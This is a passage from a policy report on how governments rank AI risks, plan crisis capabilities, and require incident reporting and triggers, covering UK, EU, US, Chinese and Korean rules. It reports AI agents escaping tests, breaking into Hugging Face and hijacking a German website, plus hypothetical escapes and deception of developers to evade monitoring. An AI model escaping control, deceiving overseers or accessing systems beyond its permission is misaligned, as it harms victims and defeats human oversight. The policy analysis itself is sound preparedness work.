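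However, those contests use questions that are answered within months, and a bot that predicts elections well may still be poor at judging a rare disaster five years away. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions as another unsolved problem. These are questions about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how much a law requiring outside safety tests would reduce the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack. A government needs this kind of estimate to decide where to spend its money, but so far neither the experts nor the bots have provided one that anybody can check.

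## How governments rank risks, and planning without likelihoods

Governments usually rank risks by scoring each one for likelihood and impact and plotting the scores on a grid. This is hard for emerging AI risks because estimates of their likelihood differ widely. Two recent proposals leave likelihood out. One sorts risks by urgency and potential damage, and the other starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis.

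### How the UK scores a risk

The UK is a useful example because it publishes much of its method. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describe the process:

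1. A lead department takes ownership of the risk, as the health department does for pandemics.
2. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event once it has left out highly unlikely extremes.
3. It scores the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences for human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
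4. It scores the likelihood from 1 to 5. The bands are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%.
5. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the work.

Departments estimate the likelihood of malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over the next two years and of all other risks over the next five, because the government says malicious threats change faster. But both kinds of risk go on the same grid, which can distort the comparison unless officials correct for the different periods. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. The attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3 for likelihood, while the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4.

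An older version of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, also generally required officials to have evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of the event in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. The 2026 guide's description of the method doesn't mention this minimum likelihood, so it may no longer apply. The older document also wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, so a department that used the percentage could have included risks a hundred times less likely than the intended minimum.

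The floor alone would probably not have kept out the worst AI risks. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 works out at about 1 in 80,000 a year. Another rule in the same document is a bigger obstacle, because it let officials leave out a risk if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", and thin evidence is part of what makes a risk emerging. Drawing on interviews with 12 civil servants, Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment doesn't sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

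### AI as a long-running risk

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them.

Departments must still show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. AI, for instance, can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This approach to AI's effect on existing threats is sensible because a separate entry for "AI cyberattacks" would partly duplicate the entries for cyberattacks.

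It works less well for loss of control. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so it was an acute event by any ordinary definition. In February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He said the government keeps all the risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the science department has its own AI risk register.

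The July edition added seven risks, as Defence Online (2026) reported. They include cyberattacks on water infrastructure, interference in the democratic process and a digital systems failure like the global IT outage of July 2024. None of them is about losing control of AI. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident a week later.

The label matters because the government tests its preparedness against the worst-case scenarios for acute risks. If no department has written a scenario for an AI system that escapes its developer, officials can easily complete the exercise without asking who would stop the system.

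### How a grid can put risks in the wrong order

A grid sorts numbers into bands, which can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose a government calls a risk likely if its chance is at least 10%, and serious if it would cost at least £1 billion. The two risks below are invented.

| | AI-assisted attack on a payment system | Wave of deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9% | 11% |
| Loss if it happens | £10 billion | £1.1 billion |
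| Position on the grid | Unlikely, serious | Likely, serious |
| Expected loss | £900 million | £121 million |

The fraud ranks higher on the grid because it is just above both cut-offs, while the attack is just below one of them. But the attack's expected loss is more than seven times as large, so a minister who funded the top-ranked risk first would be addressing the smaller expected loss.

The problem goes beyond badly chosen cut-offs. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. He also found that when the more likely risks tend to be less harmful, a grid can do worse than choosing at random.

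Many AI risks may well follow that pattern. Scams are common and each one does limited damage, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and do enormous damage. Ministers most need to compare risks as different as these, and that is where a grid is least reliable.

More bands help but don't solve the problem. In the UK's 25-cell grid, a 6% chance and a 24% chance get the same score. The 2026 grid puts a pandemic that makes half the population ill in the same cell as a failure of the drinking water supply, so nobody can tell from the grid which risk is bigger, or by how much.

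Grids do let a council or a business see dozens of very different risks on one page, and broad bands convey weak evidence better than a figure like 7.3%. Expected loss is also an imperfect measure, since a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster that the country could never recover from. Publishing each department's estimated range beside the cell would be a simple improvement, because readers could then see when two risks are close and when the grid has misranked them.

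### A top-ranked risk with the wrong plan

A government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for it badly. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk assessments from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year and would kill 750,000 people in the reasonable worst case.

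By 2019 the death toll in the worst-case flu scenario had risen to 820,000. In the only other scenario for a new human disease, officials assumed 200 deaths. They had based that scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, although their expert committee had warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak of that kind.

The UK therefore planned for a flu that infected half the country, and assumed that basic contact tracing would stop anything else. Covid-19 was a coronavirus, like SARS, but it spread on the scale of the flu scenario. People could also pass it on without symptoms, which the plans hadn't anticipated.

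The flu plan also treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and concentrated on coping with them, so officials gave too little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that might have slowed the disease. The Inquiry doubts that a national plan for SARS ever existed, although the published risk assessments repeatedly referred to one.

None of these mistakes would have shown up on the grid. A pandemic was one of the biggest risks to the country, but a score for likelihood and impact doesn't show how a disease spreads or what would stop it.

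The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government ranks AI-assisted cyberattacks first and prepares for criminal gangs, with more detectives, sanctions and advice on ransom demands. Little of that would have helped against the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because there was no gang to arrest and nobody was demanding money. The most urgent job was to find out whose agents they were and get them switched off.

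The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk. It also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, that likelihood should count for less and that impact and preparedness should drive decisions. Katharine Hammond, who until 2020 ran the unit in charge of the assessment, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Her objection is fair, because three scenarios for each of today's 87 risks would mean 261 scenarios to write, score and review.

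The government has since fixed part of the problem. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing how to include several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

In its November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference ranks AI risks without estimating their likelihood. The report is Chinese-led, with two of the three co-leads and the whole writing group working at Chinese institutions or for the conference itself. The third co-lead, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Huawei, Baidu, the British Standards Institution and the French safety group SaferAI. Like the UN panel's report, the report leaves out military uses.

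The report draws on model tests, incident records and expert assessments to describe five areas of risk.

| Area | What it covers | Evidence | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents and rapid growth | Substantial and rising |
| Information integrity | False and synthetic content | Content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial, with a growing reach |
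| Critical systems | AI failures in health care, finance, transport, energy and government | More high-risk uses | Increasing |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and independent judgement | Long-term effects still emerging | Limited, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, spread of dangerous capabilities | Mainly tests and expert assessments | Beginning to appear |

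The report then sorts particular situations, rather than whole areas, by urgency and consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Each combination calls for a different response. The examples in the last column don't come from the report.

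| Urgency | Consequences | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Prompt containment, such as warnings to victims and coordination between platforms | A deepfake investment scam |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Sustained monitoring and early adjustment | Students who stop learning to write |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before release, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and a way to shut the system down | A model that can break into well-defended networks |
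| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine oversight and periodic review | An office chatbot that gets meeting times wrong |

The report cites an experiment that shows why monitoring suits some harms. Nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better in practice, but after they lost the tutor they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI tools. There was no single incident for a school to contain, but a ministry that tracked exam results could spot the problem and change how schools use the tutor.

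Monitoring can measure a change without explaining it, though. The report cites the Bank of Korea's finding that the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, but the bank couldn't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire.

This scheme has an advantage over a ranking because it gives officials a type of response instead of a position on a list. It also lets them move a risk when circumstances change. A sharp rise in use or a cluster of similar incidents is supposed to prompt a new assessment.

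But the scheme is still a grid with only two levels on each axis, and the report sets no thresholds for either. Two careful officials could easily disagree about the cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026, and their answers would lead to very different budgets. One might call the weaknesses less urgent and choose monitoring, because nobody has documented any harm. The other might point out that replacing the old methods will be slow, so the time to intervene is already running out.

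The scheme also doesn't rank risks that get the same response. If ten risks need safeguards before release and a regulator has the staff to check only three, it needs another way to choose. Safeguards "before release" can come too late, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Planning by what a government must be able to do

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from the response instead of the risk. They imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down.

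Military planners have long worked this way, and in 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 disaster scenarios to draw up a national list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues apply the idea to four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

For each class they chose three either-or questions, which give eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether a few actors or many have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination, so that the scenarios would differ as much as possible. Where several fitted, they chose a more severe one. Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

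The team also listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Raters compare every capability with every scenario. They first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
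- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

They then score how effective the capability would be and how much harm it would cause to others, each from 1 to 3.

#### One capability, step by step

Take the capability to contain a deployed AI system, which could mean ordering a company to suspend it. Suppose that thousands of businesses use the same company's AI agent, and one night it starts breaking into hospital networks, although nobody intended this. A rater might reason as follows, though these ratings are invented:

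1. **Applicable: yes.** The attack has started, and the government has a reason to stop it.
2. **Effectiveness: 3 out of 3.** The agent runs on the company's own servers, so suspending it ends the attack.
3. **Necessary: yes.** Hospitals can't all block the agent by themselves before it does serious damage.
4. **Side effects: 2 out of 3.** Pharmacies that use the agent to manage prescriptions lose it without warning.
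5. **Deployable: no.** No official has the legal power to order a suspension within hours, and nobody knows whom to call at the company at night.

The planner then applies a decision rule, which expresses what the government cares about most. The paper tests five.

| Rule | What a capability needs | Result in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, and no severe side effects | Passes |
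| Decisive only | Highly effective, and no severe side effects | Passes |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, with only financial or operational costs | Fails because of the pharmacies |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | Passes |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence | Fails because the crisis is national |

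The planner repeats this for every scenario and counts how often the capability passes. A cautious government can use the "do no harm" rule, and a more interventionist one can use "decisive only", with the same ratings.

None of the five rules covers whether the capability is deployable. A government should check this separately, because it should first prepare capabilities that pass most of the rules and can't be improvised. In this example, it would pass a law on emergency suspensions and keep a list of night-time contacts.

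### What the pilot found

The results are very preliminary. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. They write that they hold the specific ranking "lightly".

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a full study confirms this, a government could start developing both capabilities before it agrees on how likely each threat is or how much risk to accept.

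However, the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the rules have a lot in common. Under four of the five, a capability passes even if it is only partly effective, and coordination helps at least a little in almost any crisis. Under "decisive only", the one rule that requires a major effect, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination is still worth preparing because it is cheap, but a government that prepared nothing else might be unable to stop the agent from attacking hospitals.

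The ratings also suggest that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities before a crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36%. This is plausible, since many countries already have agencies that respond to cyberattacks, but few have one for an AI system that its developer can't stop.

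Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, a government that paid for 11 of them could still fail, and partial preparation might be almost useless. This would be important to a finance ministry, but it depends on a few people's judgement of which capabilities have no substitute in situations no government has faced.

### What each approach is good for

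Likelihoods let a government compare different uses of its money. Suppose a programme costs £50 million a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost £20 billion. If the yearly chance is 1%, the programme prevents an expected loss of £100 million a year and is good value. If the chance is 0.01%, it prevents an expected loss of only £1 million a year. A planner who refuses to consider likelihood can't tell these cases apart, or say whether the money would do more good in flood defences.

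Nobody knows whether the chance is closer to 1% or 0.01%. Officials can partly get around this by working out the break-even point, which here is 0.5% a year. They then need to judge only whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If some experts' estimates are well above it and others are well below, officials should tell the minister that experts disagree instead of choosing a number in the middle.

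Planning by capability avoids this false precision, but the choice of scenarios can distort the results. In the American exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a capability helps in 6 of 8 cyberattack scenarios and 2 of the other 24, or 25% of the total. Adding eight similar cyberattack scenarios would raise its score to 35%, even though the actual risks are the same.

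Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this. Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because an outcome that appears in more of the scenarios then counts for more, as if it were more likely. Their either-or questions at least let a critic see which choices the team made and what it left out. The team also compared its scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK government had drawn up for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of those worlds, but the set fitted a world of very fast AI progress better than a slow one.

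The method also takes a lot of expert time. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means 1,820 comparisons with five ratings each, so one person would have to make 9,100 judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but says their ratings must first be checked against those of experts.

For common harms such as fraud, where governments have data on losses, comparing expected losses works best, and a grid only discards information. For rare and severe harms, where estimates are little better than guesses, it makes more sense to plan by capability and limit the budget with a break-even calculation. The World Internet Conference's scheme is most useful earlier, when officials have a long list of risks and need to decide quickly what kind of response each one requires.

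The UK could try this with its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which checks 23 kinds of emergency response. In 2026, a dedicated team challenged the assessment's results for the first time. Officials could add a scenario in which a developer can't stop its AI system, without having to agree on how likely that is.

Governments would also need to decide who is in charge. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK stop relying on a lead department for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described the lead-department model as the UK's approach, although it said it had strengthened its own role. If an AI agent attacked hospitals, banks and cloud companies at once, the attack would involve at least three departments, with no obvious lead.

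Better planning won't help much without funding. A House of Lords committee reported in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the UK Treasury's rules favour short-term gains and discourage spending on prevention. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister in charge of resilience, told the committee that no minister will ever persuade the Treasury to spend more on "something that is not happening". The committee cited research that found reducing disaster risk saves, on average, about four times what it costs, though no one has shown that this figure applies to AI.

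Capability planning doesn't solve this problem either. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so a government following their method would know which capabilities it needs but not when to start funding them.

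## Alerts, reporting duties and the choice of when to act

Even a well-prepared government will act too late if nobody warns it in time. Several jurisdictions now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and the EU also gives independent experts a formal way to issue alerts. The table shows the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Law | Start date | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
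|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with full enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
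| China's cybersecurity incident rules | November 2025 | Network operators, whether or not they use AI | Cyberspace authorities, sector regulators or the police | 1 to 4 hours |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The science ministry | None for a single incident |

These laws leave some gaps. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, California might not require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law would apply.

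### How a warning reaches the EU's AI Office

A panel of 60 independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" about a model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is advanced enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The panel can therefore send an alert before any harm occurs or a company admits to a problem.

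More than half of the panel's members, or at least 31, must vote for an alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the case. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information can delay the decision. If the panel lacks information, a third of its members can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

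Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the twelve months before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

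The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping control. A month later, the European Commission's page about the panel mentioned the meeting but no alert. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-led the World Internet Conference's report, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. An alert from the panel would therefore not be fully independent of the expert reviews governments already read.

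Companies provide the other main source of warnings. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

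- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report months after the event without missing the deadline. In spring 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission's spokesperson didn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late.

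The Commission can also respond to a new danger by adding to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes AI that screens job applicants. It must review the list every year. It can add a use without a new law if the use falls within one of eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

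This power would work well for a harmful new way of marking exams, but probably not for chatbots that reinforce delusions, because none of the eight areas clearly covers companionship. A new listing may also have little immediate effect, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main duties for listed uses, in some cases until December 2027.

### What the AI Office can do with a warning

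Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press reported. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and ask the company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that doesn't comply. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. The two articles suggest that he overstates the case, but he has a point about the limits of this power, since a company willing to pay the fine could leave the model online.

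The first requests for information went to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. They cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

Testing models may be harder. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It also quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog."

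### Reporting laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model needs its strictest rules. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
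- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The last category doesn't require harm, so it could cover some near misses. But it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company must also tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

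SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This could reveal a danger before a model is released. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from checking them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without identifying details.

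New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. A company covered by both laws will probably prepare for the shorter deadline, so New York's rule could speed up reports to California too.

There is no comparable federal duty. In August 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for companies to submit models for up to 30 days of government review before release, according to the Center for AI Safety. The review covers hacking abilities, and officials do not plan to publish the details. Two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, though someone would still have to decide when to do so.

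### China and South Korea

China has the shortest deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively major cybersecurity incident, and most other operators have four hours. The theft of millions of people's personal data by an AI agent would probably qualify, but a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions would not, because no network or data is compromised. China's separate rules for generative AI require companies to stop illegal content and report it to the authorities.

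A one-hour deadline also has drawbacks. An engineer who has just discovered a break-in may not know whether an AI agent caused it, and writing a report takes time away from stopping the attack. The EU's code partly avoids these problems with a short first report, followed by fuller ones.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report to the science ministry on how they have done this. But the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident, so the ministry might not learn that a model has escaped until the company next reports on its safety work. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

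### One escape under two laws

Suppose a Californian company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model is large enough to be covered by both the EU's and California's laws, and the company has signed the EU's code. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model leaves its test environment, breaks into a Dutch firm's servers and copies customers' personal data. Nobody gets hurt. The company finds out on Wednesday 3 March.

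| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company report it? | Probably, if the Act covers the test | Only if the agent deceived the company in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe |
| To whom? | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services |
| When is the first report due? | 8 March | 18 March |
| What follows? | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | No fixed schedule |
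| What can the authority do? | Demand documents, test the model, and ask for fixes or a withdrawal | Pass the report to other parts of the government |
| What is the maximum fine for breaking the law? | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million. Such a company could easily pay California's fine, although the state's attorney general could also sue under other laws, as the state did over the Hugging Face break-in.

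Small changes to the scenario would change whether the law requires a report. If the agent had escaped through a security gap that someone had left open, it would have deceived nobody, and California would not require a report. If it had disguised its activity to avoid the company's monitoring, California might require one, but the company would be the first to judge whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the Dutch firm's firewall had stopped the agent, the EU would not require a report, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm.

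Under EU data protection law, the Dutch firm must also report the theft to the Dutch data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of discovering it. A regulator might therefore hear from the victim before the AI company has noticed anything. But the data protection authority doesn't supervise AI models, and the victim may not know that its attacker was an AI agent, so the AI Office could still be unaware of the attack.

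### Does the EU's law cover tests?

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, according to MLex, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. Both sides of the dispute can cite this wording, because its drafters don't seem to have planned for a test that enters the real world by accident.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of real-world testing supports their argument, because it describes a temporary test that someone runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody meant to test an escaped agent there.

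The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage risks from development as well as from release and use. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

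The case for coverage seems strongest when the escaped model is a new version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat later development of a model by the same company as part of that model's life, so the company already has duties for the new version. The case is much weaker for a company's first model, or one trained from scratch. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which have the final say.

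*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act can cover some academic research despite its exceptions. Deleting the research exemption would be a poor solution because it could burden university researchers who never run a dangerous agent. Lawmakers could instead specify that the exemption ends once a model acts on systems outside the test without their owners' permission.

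Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption turns out to cover escapes, he wants the Act updated. The Commission is considering formal investigations, which could settle the question, but a company could challenge the result in court for years. In the meantime, companies can use the uncertainty as an excuse not to report.

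### How ready 24 countries are

Most countries have less in place than the EU or California. The World Internet Conference used public documents to assess how prepared 24 countries were as of 31 August 2026. It rated each country on 22 indicators, using five tiers, and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Task | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
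| Spotting and monitoring signs of risk | About two thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment | About a fifth |

The World Internet Conference's figure of "fewer than 30%" for incident and near-miss reporting is about six countries. Many more countries can monitor risks than can expect companies to report them. A country without such reporting can follow published research and the news, but it may never hear about a failure inside a company.

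The assessment could score some countries too low on reporting because it counts only rules that specifically mention AI. China's one-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents, for example, would add nothing to its score. Yet if an AI agent hacked into a bank, that general rule might be more useful than a vague duty written for AI. The World Internet Conference also acknowledges that a country may have an arrangement even if no document describing it was found.

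The score could be too high in other cases because a single EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, and can raise all three scores at once. If all three are among the six or so countries with stable reporting, about half of this progress comes from one law, and a court ruling that the law doesn't cover tests would weaken all three.

The sample isn't representative either, since it includes 13 high-income countries but only three lower-middle- or low-income ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The assessment found that wealthier countries are generally better prepared, so the worldwide share is probably lower than a quarter.

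### Triggers agreed in advance

Once an incident has been reported, government officials may still spend months debating whether it is serious enough to act on. A trigger, which is a rule of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must follow", settles part of that debate beforehand. For example, a model that can take over a well-defended network might have to stay off the market until it has stronger safeguards.

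AI companies already have triggers like this in their safety policies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might be the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI could do this without waiting for a criminal to use Astra or estimating how likely that was.

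Mengesha and colleagues see the main advantage of triggers as fixing who acts and how "without needing to predict when". People who expect a dangerous ability in 2 years can agree on the same trigger as people who expect it in 20, because the rule has no effect until the ability arrives. Agreeing on a rule fairly is also easier before anyone knows which company will trip it first.

However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody outside can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in spring 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, although the two models seemed similarly capable of carrying out a cyberattack. Either decision may have been reasonable,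 but the safety of a hospital that needed time to strengthen its defences depended on the less cautious company.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promises to do so only under certain conditions, but the trigger is likely to weaken as competition grows. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and exposing them to fines if they don't follow it. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so one with a lax framework faces less risk of a fine than one with a strict framework.

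A government could set its own triggers for action and choose who measures them. For example, a rule could apply when the government's testing institute finds that a model takes over a hardened network in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The cybersecurity agency would then have to warn companies within a week, and the developer would have to show a regulator its safeguards within two weeks. The rule would also have to define "hardened", since two testers have already used the word differently when testing the same model.

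Chance can also cause false alarms and missed alerts. If 5 successes in 10 attempts trigger an alert, a model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger it in about 37% of tests, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it in about 17%. More attempts would reduce these errors. It would also help to match the response to the strength of the evidence, with a warning after the first test and a restriction only after a second tester confirms the result.

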